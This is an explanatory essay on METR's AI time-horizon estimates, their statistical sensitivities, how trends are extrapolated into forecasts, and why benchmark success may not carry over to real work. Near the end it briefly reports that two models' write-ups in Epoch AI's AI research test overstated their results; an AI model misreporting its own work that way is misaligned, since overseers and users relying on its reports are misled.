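In a March note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) examined how much its estimates depend on the analysis. The choice of tasks matters most, often shifting an estimate by a factor of two in either direction. The suite has only about 230 tasks, ranging from one second to 30 hours. If the tasks of a given length happen to favour one skill, an agent with that skill will get a longer horizon than its general ability warrants. The published confidence intervals include this uncertainty, but not uncertainty about the shape of the curve or the human times.

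The note also estimates how recent models' horizons would move under other changes:

| Change to the analysis | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Use another reasonable curve | Up to 35% lower | Up to 100% higher |
| Use only private tasks | Usually within 5–10%, but 40% lower for Opus 4.6 | Lower for most recent models |
| Correct for noise in human times | Perhaps 30% lower, with anything from 0% to 60% possible | Perhaps 20% higher, with anything from 0% to 50% possible |
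| Remove the regularisation mistake | Up to 20% lower | Generally higher |

The curve matters because agents sometimes fail very easy tasks. On a steep logistic curve, an agent with a long horizon should almost never fail them, and the likelihood drops sharply when it does. Suppose the curve gives a 99.9% chance on a task that the agent passes only 90% of the time. The expression in brackets is then −0.69, the same as for a curve that gives 50%. A shallower curve avoids such penalties, so the fitting program produces one, which lowers the 80% horizon and raises the 50% horizon.

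METR demonstrated this by altering Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. The altered results were strictly better than the real ones, yet the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon nearly doubled to more than two hours. Both horizons changed because removing the failures on easy tasks made the fitted curve steeper.

METR tried several alternatives. One multiplied every predicted chance of success by 0.995 to allow for occasional mistakes on trivial tasks. Others used curves with different shapes or followed local averages. For Opus 4.6, the 50% horizons from reasonable methods varied by a factor of about 1.5, and the 80% horizons by a factor of about 2. Most other models varied less because their horizons were further from the length of the suite's longest tasks.

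To compare the curves, METR left out one family of tasks at a time, fitted each curve to the rest, and predicted the missing results. A logistic curve with the same slope for every agent predicted best, which suggests that estimating a separate slope for each agent adds more noise than information. With the shared slope, METR's figures imply a 50% horizon of about 8 hours 20 minutes for Opus 4.6, roughly 30% below the published 12 hours. The published figure is therefore probably too high, although its confidence interval includes the lower one.

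The regularisation mistake also affected the slope. Regularisation penalises extreme values in a fit, and the penalty in METR's original program grew with β², which made every curve slightly too shallow. Strong agents pass most of the suite, so their curves fall to 50% near the longest tasks, and a shallower curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. When METR corrected the program on 3 March 2026, recent models' 50% horizons fell by up to 20%, while those of earlier models changed less.

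Noise in the human times is harder to correct. A task may have one of the longest recorded times partly because someone overestimated it, so the longest tasks are probably shorter on average than recorded. A strong agent that solves them then gets too much credit. Limiting every recorded length to eight hours lowered recent 50% horizons by 10% to 15%. Some models still had horizons above eight hours, so a few greatly overestimated tasks can't fully explain their long horizons.

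METR also used a method called SIMEX, short for "simulate and extrapolate". It added increasing amounts of random error to the recorded times, recalculated the horizons, and measured the trend. It then extended the trend backwards to estimate the horizon with no error. For Opus 4.6, this reduced the 50% horizon to 7 hours 38 minutes. The extrapolation is unreliable, since doubling the existing noise sometimes had no effect and sometimes raised the horizon by as much as 150%.

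These corrections overlap, so a forecaster shouldn't multiply them together. The noise correction reduced the horizon from METR's standard curve by 36%, but reduced the lower horizon from the shared-slope curve by only 6%. After the correction, four curves gave horizons for Opus 4.6 between 6 hours 49 minutes and 7 hours 51 minutes. With only private tasks, the same curves gave horizons between 5 hours 9 minutes and 5 hours 36 minutes, around the bottom of the published interval.

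### Does human time measure difficulty for AI?

All the logistic versions above assume that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for an AI system by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption using results from 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks. They used item response theory, a set of methods that examiners developed for analysing school tests. In its simplest form, every question has a difficulty, every student has an ability, and the chance of a correct answer depends on the difference between them. Nguyen and Fithian treated the tasks as questions and the AI systems as students.

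Nguyen and Fithian replaced the straight line relating difficulty to the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve whose slope could vary. The fitted curve was close to straight over most of the range but nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes. A system that can do METR's 3-minute tasks therefore needs to improve only a little to do the 30-minute ones. Going from 30 minutes to 5 hours is also a tenfold increase, but it requires a much larger improvement.

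They checked their models by dividing the task families into five groups and predicting the results for each group from the other four. Both models did better than a version of METR's method on all 12 measures of accuracy they used. Much of the improvement came from systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, for which the new estimates differed substantially from METR's and some fell outside its 95% intervals. Today's leading agents have horizons well above the flat region, so the correction matters more for the trend's earlier points than for its latest ones.

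Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that growth in horizons has been exponential, although the flat region means that part of the past growth was easier than it looked. They plotted each system's estimated ability without converting it into human time, and after rescaling, the result was almost identical to METR's chart. METR's straight-line assumption smooths over the flat region, so its estimates behave much like a measure of general ability on the suite. The chart is therefore credible evidence of a steady rise in ability, but the hours and minutes on its vertical axis are less reliable.

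This conclusion applies to METR's software tasks, where human time predicts AI success well overall, but human time is not always a good predictor elsewhere. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's own work on video understanding, which found only a weak correlation between human time and AI success, and a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues, which found human time a poor predictor across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. On tests like those, a large increase in the time horizon could reflect very little change in what a system can do.

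### Why the growth rate is firmer than the level

Nguyen and Fithian took METR's human times as correct. METR's standard calculation also treats each recorded time as exact, even if it comes from a single person or a researcher's guess. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026) included the uncertainty in these times, which widened the confidence intervals for the horizons by 14%.

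An error that affects all the times in the same direction could distort the horizons much more. People differ widely in how long they take, and the people METR timed might be consistently faster or slower than typical professionals. If they differed from the norm by as much as individuals usually differ from one another, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3. A published horizon of 12 hours could then correspond to anything from about 5 to 28 hours.

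METR leaves failed human attempts out of its task lengths, which also biases its horizons. METR had said its March note didn't model these failures. Taking them into account raised horizons by 28% to 47%, whereas METR's correction for noise lowered them. The true horizons could therefore be above or below the published ones, even though most of the changes METR tried lowered recent 50% horizons.

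Doubling times were much more stable, changing by less than 10% in every version of ErnestScribbler's analysis. The formula uses the ratio h/t, so if every task really takes people twice as long as METR recorded, the same curve fits the results with h doubled. Every agent's horizon doubles, so the ratio between any two agents' horizons stays the same, and so does the doubling time.

This protection fails if the error grows with the length of the task. Suppose the best agent's measured horizon increases from one hour to eight in a year, which is three doublings, or one every four months. Now suppose METR gave its longest tasks to unusually strong people, so that a task recorded at eight hours would take a typical professional 16, while the times for one-hour tasks are accurate. The true increase is then from one hour to 16, which is four doublings, or one every three months. ErnestScribbler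 couldn't test for this bias and asked METR for the data it needed.

The choice of tasks can also change the growth rate. METR's January 2026 suite shortened the estimated doubling time by about 20%. ErnestScribbler's 10% covers only the effect of different ways of handling human times on the existing tasks.

Forecasters can still rely more on the slope of the trend than on its level. An error in the level moves every predicted date by the same amount. If the time horizon doubles every four months, an error of a factor of 2.3 shifts each date by about five months, whether the target is 20 hours or 2,000. Someone forecasting METR's own published figure can mostly ignore such an error, because it affects the starting point and the outcome equally. It matters to someone forecasting when agents will be able to do a week of a typical professional's work, because that forecast depends on the hours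 being accurate.

### METR's November 2026 update

METR's earlier suite had too few long tasks to measure horizons above 16 hours reliably. METR later added tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than the original ones, as well as open-ended tasks that call for judgement, which are harder to score. On 20 November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues published results from this harder set and reported that the capabilities most relevant to AI research were improving rapidly. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities were still improving exponentially.

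The new tasks extend the range of lengths that METR can test, but a horizon measured on them isn't directly comparable with Opus 4.6's 12 hours on the old suite. METR's January revision showed that changing the suite can change the same model's estimate. The safest way to measure growth across a change of suite is to compare models that METR has run on the same tasks.

Long tasks are also the most likely to lack human times. In the January suite, METR filled these gaps with researchers' estimates, sometimes made with an expert's advice, or with the time someone took while checking that the task worked.

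METR checked these estimates on tasks that people later completed under timed conditions, and found they were usually accurate to within a factor of about four. Under METR's model of the errors, the average of three successful timed attempts would usually be accurate to within a factor of about 1.8. If the estimates for the new tasks are no more accurate than the earlier ones, a task listed at 40 hours could easily take 10 hours or 160.

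Item response theory partly avoids the problem. A task that only the strongest agents solve is probably hard, whether or not a person has ever attempted it, so researchers can estimate its difficulty and track the agents' ability from the agents' results alone. But to express that ability in hours, they need to know how human time relates to difficulty for tasks of that length. Nguyen and Fithian warn that this relationship could become unusually flat or steep beyond the 30 hours that METR's earlier suite covered. If it became flat, horizons could rise from days to weeks with little improvement in ability.

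Cotra argues that a one-hour debugging task is almost impossible to divide among several people, but a month-long software project usually consists of parts that a team can work on separately. An agent that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might therefore make progress on projects of any size, with some copies planning the work and others carrying out the pieces. She doubts this would work completely, because people benefit from understanding the whole project, and dividing a six-month project cleanly might itself take two months. One of her colleagues has proposed measuring long tasks by the calendar time a large team would need. A project that would take one person a year but a team only two weeks would then count as a two-week task.

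## How trends in scores are extended into the future

A time horizon or benchmark score describes one agent at one date, so forecasters plot a series of these results against the agents' release dates, choose a curve that fits, and extend it past the last point. Curves that nearly match over the next few months can differ by years in when they reach a much higher level.

### Two curves

A score that can't exceed 100% can't follow a straight line for long. The best agent on Errand-100 solved 40% of the tasks in January 2027. If the best score in July is 57%, a straight line through the two points passes 100% before the end of 2028. Forecasters therefore usually fit an S-curve, which is the same logistic function that METR uses for success rates, but with the date t in place of task length:

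S(t) = σ(a + bt).

On this curve, the odds of success grow at a constant percentage rate. A rise from 40% to 57% doubles the odds, from 0.67 to 1.33. If the odds keep doubling every six months, the score reaches 73% in January 2028, 84% in July and 91% in January 2029. Each half-year adds fewer percentage points than the one before, even though the rate b is constant.

Time horizons have no upper limit, so forecasters usually give them an exponential curve:

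H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/D).

Here H₀ is the starting time horizon and D is the doubling time. On a logarithmic scale, the curve becomes a straight line with a slope of 1/D. METR fits that line only to models that set a record when they were released, because the forecast is about the best agent and weaker models would pull the line down.

METR also fitted other curves to the time horizons of models released between early 2019 and March 2025. The exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. METR rejects an S-curve for time horizons because growth has shown no sign of slowing. The early part of an S-curve looks like an exponential, so tiny differences in the data would produce very different estimates of where growth levels off.

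### From a doubling time to a date

Suppose the longest time horizon today is H hours and the target is T hours. The record has to double log₂(T/H) times, and each doubling takes D, so

wait = D × log₂(T/H).

In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported that the best public models had reached a time horizon of 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers, and that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. A working month is about 167 hours, or 6.2 times as long, so reaching it would take 2.63 doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, that would take about 9.5 months, until September 2027. At the seven months per doubling that METR found in 2025, it would take about 18 months, until around June 2028.

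| Target | Doublings from 27 hours | Wait at 3.6 months | Wait at 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working week (40 hours) | 0.6 | 2 months | 4 months |
| Working month (167 hours) | 2.6 | 9.5 months | 18 months |
| Working year (2,000 hours) | 6.2 | 22 months | 43 months |

The two rates give dates only two months apart for a working week, but almost two years apart for a working year.

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, which announced the original results in March 2025, used the seven-month doubling time to project that in under five years agents would be able to do a large fraction of the software tasks that take people days or weeks. The formula gives a similar answer. The best time horizon was then about an hour, so a working month was 7.4 doublings away. At seven months per doubling, agents would have reached it in the middle of 2029.

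Starting from 27 hours brings the date forward by about a year, even at the same slow rate, because agents have improved faster than the old trend predicted. If the record had doubled every seven months from one hour in March 2025, it would have reached about 7 hours in November 2026. This comparison is rough because METR changed its tasks between those dates.

All these waits are for a 50% success rate. Claude Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon about a tenth as long as its 50% horizon. If that ratio persists, the 80% horizon will reach any given length 3.4 doublings after the 50% horizon, or a year later at the fast rate and almost two years later at the slow one. The calculation also extends the relationship between how long a task takes humans and how difficult it is well past 30 hours, where Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that it stays the same.

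### Predicting agent scores through a rating

An agent benchmark may have results for only a handful of models, too few to determine a curve. To address this problem, Pimpale and colleagues compared six forecasting methods in February 2025.

Each of the six methods predicts a benchmark score from either a model's release date or its training compute, the amount of calculation used to train it. The two one-step methods fit the score directly to the date or the compute. The other four, the two-step methods, first predict a measure of general ability and then predict the score from that measure.

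One measure of ability is a principal component, which is a weighted sum of a model's scores on several benchmarks, with weights chosen to capture as much of the variation between models as possible. It works because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others.

The other measure is an Elo rating, a system from chess. People see answers from two models side by side and vote for the better one, and the votes determine the ratings. A model with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of the time.

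In an invented example, the leading model's Elo rating rises by 120 points a year, and every 60 points doubles the odds of solving a task on Errand-100. The odds double twice in a year, so a score of 40% becomes 73%. The first step, projecting the rating, can use the ratings of many models over several years. Only the second step, converting the rating to a score, needs results from the agent benchmark.

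Pimpale and colleagues compared the methods in a backtest on 38 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of downloadable models. They fitted each method to some of the models and measured its errors on later ones. For the real forecasts, they chose the method that predicts Elo rating from release date and then benchmark score from Elo rating. Its practical advantage is that release dates are public, whereas the leading developers rarely publish their training compute.

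The backtest was weaker evidence for agents than for ordinary language models. The leaderboard's benchmarks consist of questions and short problems, and none requires an agent to work through many steps with tools. Elo ratings also reflect which chat answers people prefer, and a model can become more pleasant to talk to without getting better at repairing software.

Pimpale and colleagues applied the method to SWE-bench Verified, Cybench and RE-Bench at two levels of capability elicitation. Low elicitation meant a simple general-purpose scaffold, and high elicitation meant the best scaffold anyone had built for the benchmark. For January 2026, they forecast a score of 54% on SWE-bench Verified with low elicitation and 87% with high. This 33-point difference is larger than the progress many forecasts predict for a year.

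An S-curve suits SWE-bench Verified and Cybench because their scores can't exceed 100%. RE-Bench scores have no such limit, so anyone who fits an S-curve to them has to choose a ceiling. That choice affects when the curve flattens and adds to the already wide uncertainty about when agents will match the human experts.

The best score on SWE-bench Verified at the end of 2025 was 80.9%, six points below the high-elicitation forecast of 87%. That is a substantial miss near the top of an S-curve, because the best agent failed 19% of the tasks when the forecast implied 13%. Still, the forecast used only release dates, ratings and a curve, and it was almost the same as the median forecast of 88% in the AI Digest survey. The best score can't be used to test the low-elicitation forecast, which assumes a deliberately basic scaffold that nobody would use to set a record.

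Pimpale and colleagues thought their forecasts might be too low, because their method left out recent gains from letting models do more computation while they answer. The high forecast instead turned out too high. The benchmark's faulty tasks may be one reason, since they limited scores to about 84% in practice and a curve that rises towards 100% would overshoot. However, some models had memorised published repairs, which raised their scores. A forecast can be close to the outcome because such errors offset each other.

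### Joining many benchmarks on one scale

An S-curve fitted to one benchmark is of little use once agents are close to the maximum score. A capability index extends the series by estimating a single ability score for each model from its results on many benchmarks, ranging from old, easy ones to new, hard ones. The best known, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), uses item response theory, which Nguyen and Fithian also used to analyse time horizons.

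Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) sets out the mathematics for a smaller index, which joins several collections of maths problems. The chance that model i answers question j correctly is

p = σ(aⱼ(θᵢ − bⱼ)).

Here θᵢ is the model's ability and bⱼ is the question's difficulty. When they are equal, the model has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The discrimination aⱼ describes how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A program finds the abilities, difficulties and discriminations that together best fit the recorded answers.

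The scale has no natural zero, because adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty would leave the predictions unchanged. Epoch AI sets the scale by giving one question a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 1. It then makes the results comparable with the ECI by rescaling them so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150.

The same formula can estimate a missing score. If Errand-100 is treated as one large question with a difficulty of 140 and a discrimination of 0.1, a model with an ability of 130 should score about 27%, and one with an ability of 150 about 73%. If a third model has not been tested on Errand-100 but its results on other benchmarks give it an ability of 145, the formula predicts a score of about 62%.

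It also shows why a saturated benchmark stops being informative. On a test with a difficulty of 100 and the same discrimination, models with abilities of 150 and 160 should score 99.3% and 99.8%, a difference that one faulty task could hide. On a test with a difficulty of 150, they should score 50% and 73%. The index can put both tests on the same scale as long as some models have taken both.

The formula is harder to apply to real benchmarks because a model may get some questions right by guessing, and faulty questions may keep even a perfect model below 100%. For an index based on WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems, Epoch AI first rescales each raw score to its position between the guessing rate and the highest achievable score. If guessing gives 25% and the ceiling is 90%, a raw score of 80% becomes 55/65, or about 85%.

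An index's units have no meaning outside the test, which Nguyen and Fithian describe as a drawback of combining so many benchmarks. They note that a time horizon of two hours refers to work a person can picture, while a score of 150 on the ECI means only that a model is stronger than one with a score of 140.

Some forecasters convert scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) into time horizons. They fit a line between the ECI score and the logarithm of the time horizon for models that have both measurements, then use the line to estimate unmeasured horizons. For example, if the time horizon doubled with every three-point increase in ECI score, a model scoring nine points above one with a two-hour horizon would have an estimated horizon of 16 hours.

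Using a line to convert index scores to hours is fairly safe for a model in the middle of the range. It is much riskier for the newest models, because the line then extends past 16 hours, where METR's earlier suite gave no reliable data points. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) found that such estimates, at an 80% success rate, were 33 times as long as the horizons OpenAI reported for its own internal work and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios combine error from the conversion with error from assuming that benchmark tasks resemble real work, so they don't measure the conversion error alone.

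### From seven months to 3.6

METR's first estimate of the doubling time, for models from 2019 to early 2025, was about seven months. By August 2025 the trend already looked faster to ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, who put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. In January 2026 METR published estimates for several periods, using both its original tasks and its enlarged suite:

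| Models included | Original tasks | Enlarged suite |
|---|---|---|
| All since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

METR did not rerun the models from before 2023, so the full-period figure for the enlarged suite uses their old time horizons.

The widely quoted estimate of "about four months" is the 131-day figure for models since 2023. By this reckoning, about half of the drop from seven months came from leaving out the early models, which reduced the estimate from 196 to 165 days on the same tasks. The rest came from enlarging the task suite, which reduced it from 165 to 131 days.

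How much of the fall to 131 days is due to the new tasks depends on which change is counted first, so there is no single correct share. Adding the new tasks first leaves the full-period estimate at 196 days, and dropping the early models then accounts for the whole fall. The new tasks made the trend bend upwards more sharply without making it steeper on average.

The column for the original tasks is better evidence that progress itself sped up. On those tasks alone, the doubling time was 196 days for all models and 109 days for models released since 2024. The 109-day estimate depends on few models, though, and METR gave no confidence interval for it. For models released since 2023, the 95% intervals overlap, at 129 to 211 days on the original tasks and 107 to 161 days on the enlarged suite. The two estimates should differ less by chance than these intervals suggest, because the intervals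 allow for an entirely new set of tasks, while the two suites share most of their tasks.

The November 2026 doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, implies faster growth than the earlier headline figure of 131 days, but slower growth than the 89 days METR had already found for models since 2024. Kinniment and colleagues used both newer models and harder tasks, so comparing the headline figures doesn't show how much each change contributed to the difference.

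In April 2026 Epoch AI looked for acceleration in METR's time horizons and in three indices (the ECI, the maths index and the WeirdML index). It fitted eight curves to each, including a straight line, a line with a bend, and several curves that become steadily steeper. To imitate a forecaster who had only the data available at the time, it fitted each curve to the early models, measured the errors on later ones, then added the next model and repeated. Its main test was the errors over the following six months.

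Epoch AI's best forecasts came from two separate lines, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer. A single straight line did worse on three of the four measures. When reasoning models arrived in 2024, ability jumped once and then rose two to three times as fast as before. Other curves that bend upward did nearly as well as the two lines on each measure, so Epoch AI could not settle on one growth rate.

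A trend line drawn through a one-time jump overstates the lasting rate of growth. Suppose time horizons double every seven months for 28 months, and a new technique also quadruples them once during that period. The total is six doublings in 28 months, or one every 4.7 months. Extending that rate assumes another fourfold jump every 28 months. Epoch AI found a faster slope as well as a jump, so the jump explains only part of the recent acceleration.

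More frequent releases can also make progress look faster, because a trend fitted to the scores gives more weight to the later period, which has more data points. Epoch AI checked for this by drawing lines between successive records and fitting the trend to the daily values along them, and its conclusions stayed the same.

### The long trend or the recent one

Most of the disagreement over how far to extend these trends concerns reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, a program checks the results, and the training strengthens whatever led to success. Developers began using far more of it in 2024, around the time the trend became steeper.

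People who prefer the long trend argue that growth from reinforcement learning must slow down, because expanding it took little extra computing power only while it was small. If a developer spends 99 units of computing power on ordinary training and 1 unit on reinforcement learning, ten times as much reinforcement learning raises the total from 100 to 109. Another tenfold increase raises it to 199, and a third to 1,099. After that, reinforcement learning can grow only as fast as the developer's whole supply of computing power. On this view, the rapid growth of 2024 and 2025 was a one-time catch-up, and doubling times should have started to return towards seven months in 2026 or 2027.

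The six-year trend uses more data than a recent period does. Developers changed their methods several times in those years, so the trend already includes bursts and slowdowns. A recent period chosen because progress looked fast was probably fast partly by luck.

In the summer of 2025 the evidence didn't clearly favour either side. ryan_greenblatt had seen reasonable arguments that a large increase in reinforcement learning would produce very fast progress that year, perhaps a time horizon of eight hours by August. Progress turned out to be only somewhat faster than the historical rate (about 50% faster, by his estimate), and no new model made a very large jump.

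Results from 2026 have fit the recent, faster trend better than the long-run one. In January, Cotra calculated that at the long-run rate, the record would rise from about five hours to just under 20 by the end of the year. She raised her median forecast to 24 hours in case the faster rate was real. Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after the previous record-holder, then reached an estimated 12 hours. That single estimate was too noisy to show which trend was right, but by November the record on METR's harder tasks was 27 hours.

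METR had access to Anthropic's internal data when it wrote *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the summary of METR's findings in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Anthropic's own version of the ECI rose about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as it had before. AI help with research was probably the main reason the faster pace continued.

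This responds to the argument about reinforcement learning but doesn't refute it. Gains from reinforcement learning may be shrinking as predicted while AI systems that speed up their own development make up the difference. Outsiders also can't check much of the case. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations.

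The choice of trend also depends on the ability being forecast. The measures on which Epoch AI found acceleration are mostly about programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answer and reinforcement learning works best. The WeirdML index showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted it best. That benchmark gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that developers have had little reason to train for. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a moderate change. The faster rate is a better guide to METR's software tasks than to abilities that are hard to check automatically.

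For software tasks over the next year, the recent trend is better supported. It did better in Epoch AI's test of six-month forecasts, and the slowdown expected from the reinforcement-learning argument had not appeared by November 2026. A 167-hour time horizon before the end of 2027 is therefore more likely than the seven-month rate implies. A time horizon of one working year is more than six doublings away, and none of these backtests measured errors more than twelve months ahead, so a forecaster has good reason to spread the probability across both dates, late 2028 and mid-2030, as well as earlier and later ones.

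## How far success on tests carries over to real work

If METR's recent trend continues, the best agent will reach a time horizon of one working month around September 2027. Even if that forecast is right about the test, the agent may still disappoint an employer who gives it a month of real work. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, people widely share METR's chart, often implying that AI systems may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers.

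Agents may do worse at real jobs than on tests because test tasks are tidier, scoring programs accept work that a person would reject, and many jobs need a success rate far above 50%. These gaps may close at different speeds.

### Tidy tasks and messy work

Kwa and colleagues rated the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks in METR's suite on 16 "messiness" factors, such as whether resources are limited, whether the problem is novel, and whether the environment changes during the work. Among tasks of equal length, agents did worse on the messier ones. However, success rates rose at similar speeds on the messier and cleaner tasks, with no sign of a plateau on the messier ones.

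That supports extending the trend, but only over a narrow range of messiness. The jobs that matter most to forecasters are messier than any task in the comparison. The average task had about 3 of the 16 messiness factors and none had more than 8, while Kwa and colleagues thought that writing a good research paper would have between 9 and 15.

Kwa and colleagues also examined why 63 runs failed. Repeating an action that had already failed accounted for 12 of 31 failures by a 2023 version of GPT-4, but only 2 of 32 by the newer o1. Giving up too early accounted for 8 of GPT-4's failures and 16 of o1's, although o1 was failing on harder tasks. Agents still struggled when they got no clear feedback or had to seek out information they hadn't been given.

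Time horizons also depend on how well the people being timed know the project. When METR tested agents on problems from its own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix them as the staff who maintained the code. The agents did about as well as expected from the contractors' times, but worse than expected from the maintainers' times. At those ratios, a 12-hour horizon measured in contractor time corresponds to between 40 minutes and 2 hours 24 minutes of a maintainer's time.

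### Work that passes the tests but isn't finished

In August 2025 METR published a research update comparing algorithmic scoring, done by a program, with holistic scoring, in which a person judges the whole piece of work. METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 real tasks from two large open-source software projects. The agent's code passed the developers' own tests 38% of the time. METR then reviewed the code as a project's maintainer would and found that none of it was fit to add to the project without changes. Common faults were missing tests, poor documentation, bad formatting and code that was hard to maintain.

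A score of zero makes the agent look less useful than it was. METR estimated that a person would need another 20 to 30 minutes to fix the solutions that passed the tests, about a third of the time an experienced developer would have needed for the whole task. The study is also small, with the agent passing the tests on only about seven of 18 tasks (38%), and the model is now old. Some of the faults should be easy to remove, because a developer can write a program that checks formatting or counts missing tests and then train a model against it. It is harder to write a program that checks whether code will be easy to maintain.

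### When half the time isn't enough

A job needs more reliability when failures are harder to notice. If a computer can check a mathematical proof, one correct proof in 20 attempts is valuable. An accounts department that can spot a wrong payment only by redoing the work gains little from an agent that is right 80% of the time.

OpenAI has published success rates for work its staff hand to agents. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference (running trained models).

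These figures are lower than METR's results would suggest. With the record horizon of 27 hours and the slope of 0.6 found for Claude Opus 4.6, an agent should complete about 79% of three-hour tasks on METR's formula. At the same slope, a 46% success rate on three-hour tasks corresponds to a horizon of about 2 hours 20 minutes, roughly a twelfth of the record.

The gap is about as large at an 80% success rate. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports Naam's estimates that the 80% horizon on real work is 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and about nine minutes at Google. The same 27-hour agent should have an 80% horizon of about 2 hours 40 minutes, ten times OpenAI's figure. This tenfold gap is much smaller than the 33-fold gap Naam found by converting scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so the conversion may account for much of his larger ratio.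 My comparison assumes that OpenAI's agents were about as capable as METR's record-holder.

Two things could make the gap look larger than it is. If OpenAI measured its tasks in its own researchers' hours, familiarity alone could explain a tenfold difference, since METR's contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers. Some of the tasks may also be impossible, an objection that Naam answers in an addendum. Impossible tasks greatly shorten the horizon at high success rates. For example, an agent with a 50% horizon of two hours and a slope of 0.8 has an 80% horizon of 21 minutes. If 15% of tasks at every length are impossible, the agent must complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, so its 80% horizon falls to under four minutes.

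OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company had built an "automated research intern", able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This is compatible with an 80% horizon of 16 minutes, meaning an 80% success rate on tasks that take a person 16 minutes, because the post gives no success rate and people at OpenAI still define the tasks and judge the results.

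### Time horizons in other fields

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the time-horizon method to nine benchmarks, often using rough estimates of how long the tasks take people. On programming contests, mathematics contests and science questions, the best models had horizons of about 50 to 200 minutes or more, and these were doubling every two to six months. On OSWorld and a similar test of web browsing, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter. The horizon for Tesla's self-driving software was doubling about every 20 months.

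Computer use has since caught up a long way, as agents now score above 85% on OSWorld-Verified. A forecaster who treated the short horizons of 2025 as a lasting weakness would have been wrong. Driving is a reason not to assume that every field catches up at the same speed.

Even within software, the growth rate depends on the test. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of about 70 days on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's tasks. They suspected that the difference came from the human completion times, because SWE-bench Verified uses estimates for engineers who know the code, and these may be too low, especially for the easier tasks.

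### Judgement and open-ended work

METR added several open-ended tasks in November 2026. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America reports that the researchers considered none of the designs useful. In another task, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

The models had improved, though. METR had rated their test designs "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, but it rated Claude Opus 5.5's "borderline above the bar". As Faisal notes, there are few judgement tasks, so METR can't yet estimate how fast models are improving on them.

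Epoch AI tested models on a harder kind of open-ended work in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). It asked them to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently found, which the models had not seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated their results, which is a problem for anyone who wants to hand over research without checking it. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the method, so their results don't show whether they could have invented it.

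Results on freelance work are very different. The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) consists of 240 projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, in fields such as animation, architecture and data analysis. People judge whether a client would find the agent's work at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

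The median project took a freelancer 11.5 hours. With a slope of 0.6, METR's formula gives an agent with GPT-5's horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes a 27% chance of completing a project of that length, about ten times the best agent's actual success rate in 2025. For an agent with a 27-hour horizon, the formula gives 63%, while the actual rate was 41.3%. The comparison is rough because the projects vary greatly in length and METR changed its tasks between the two dates. Still, on projects that people judged as a whole, the gap between predicted and actual success narrowed in 13 months from a factor of about ten to about 1.5.

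### A delay or a different trend

These results fit two accounts of how tests relate to work. On one account, agents learn to do a tidy task first and the messy version some time later, with a roughly constant delay. A forecaster then only has to move the dates back. If the horizon on tests is H(t) and the delay is L, the horizon on real work is H(t − L), and the ratio between them is

H(t) / H(t − L) = 2^(L/D),

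where D is the doubling time. A tenfold gap is 3.3 doublings, so at 3.6 months per doubling it amounts to a delay of about a year. Naam's 33-fold gap would be a delay of about 18 months.

The other account is that some abilities do not follow the measured trend at all. Epoch AI found acceleration mostly in work that a program can check. Choosing a research direction gives slow and ambiguous feedback, so progress there may depend on different methods. If so, a longer time horizon on software tasks would not predict when that progress comes.

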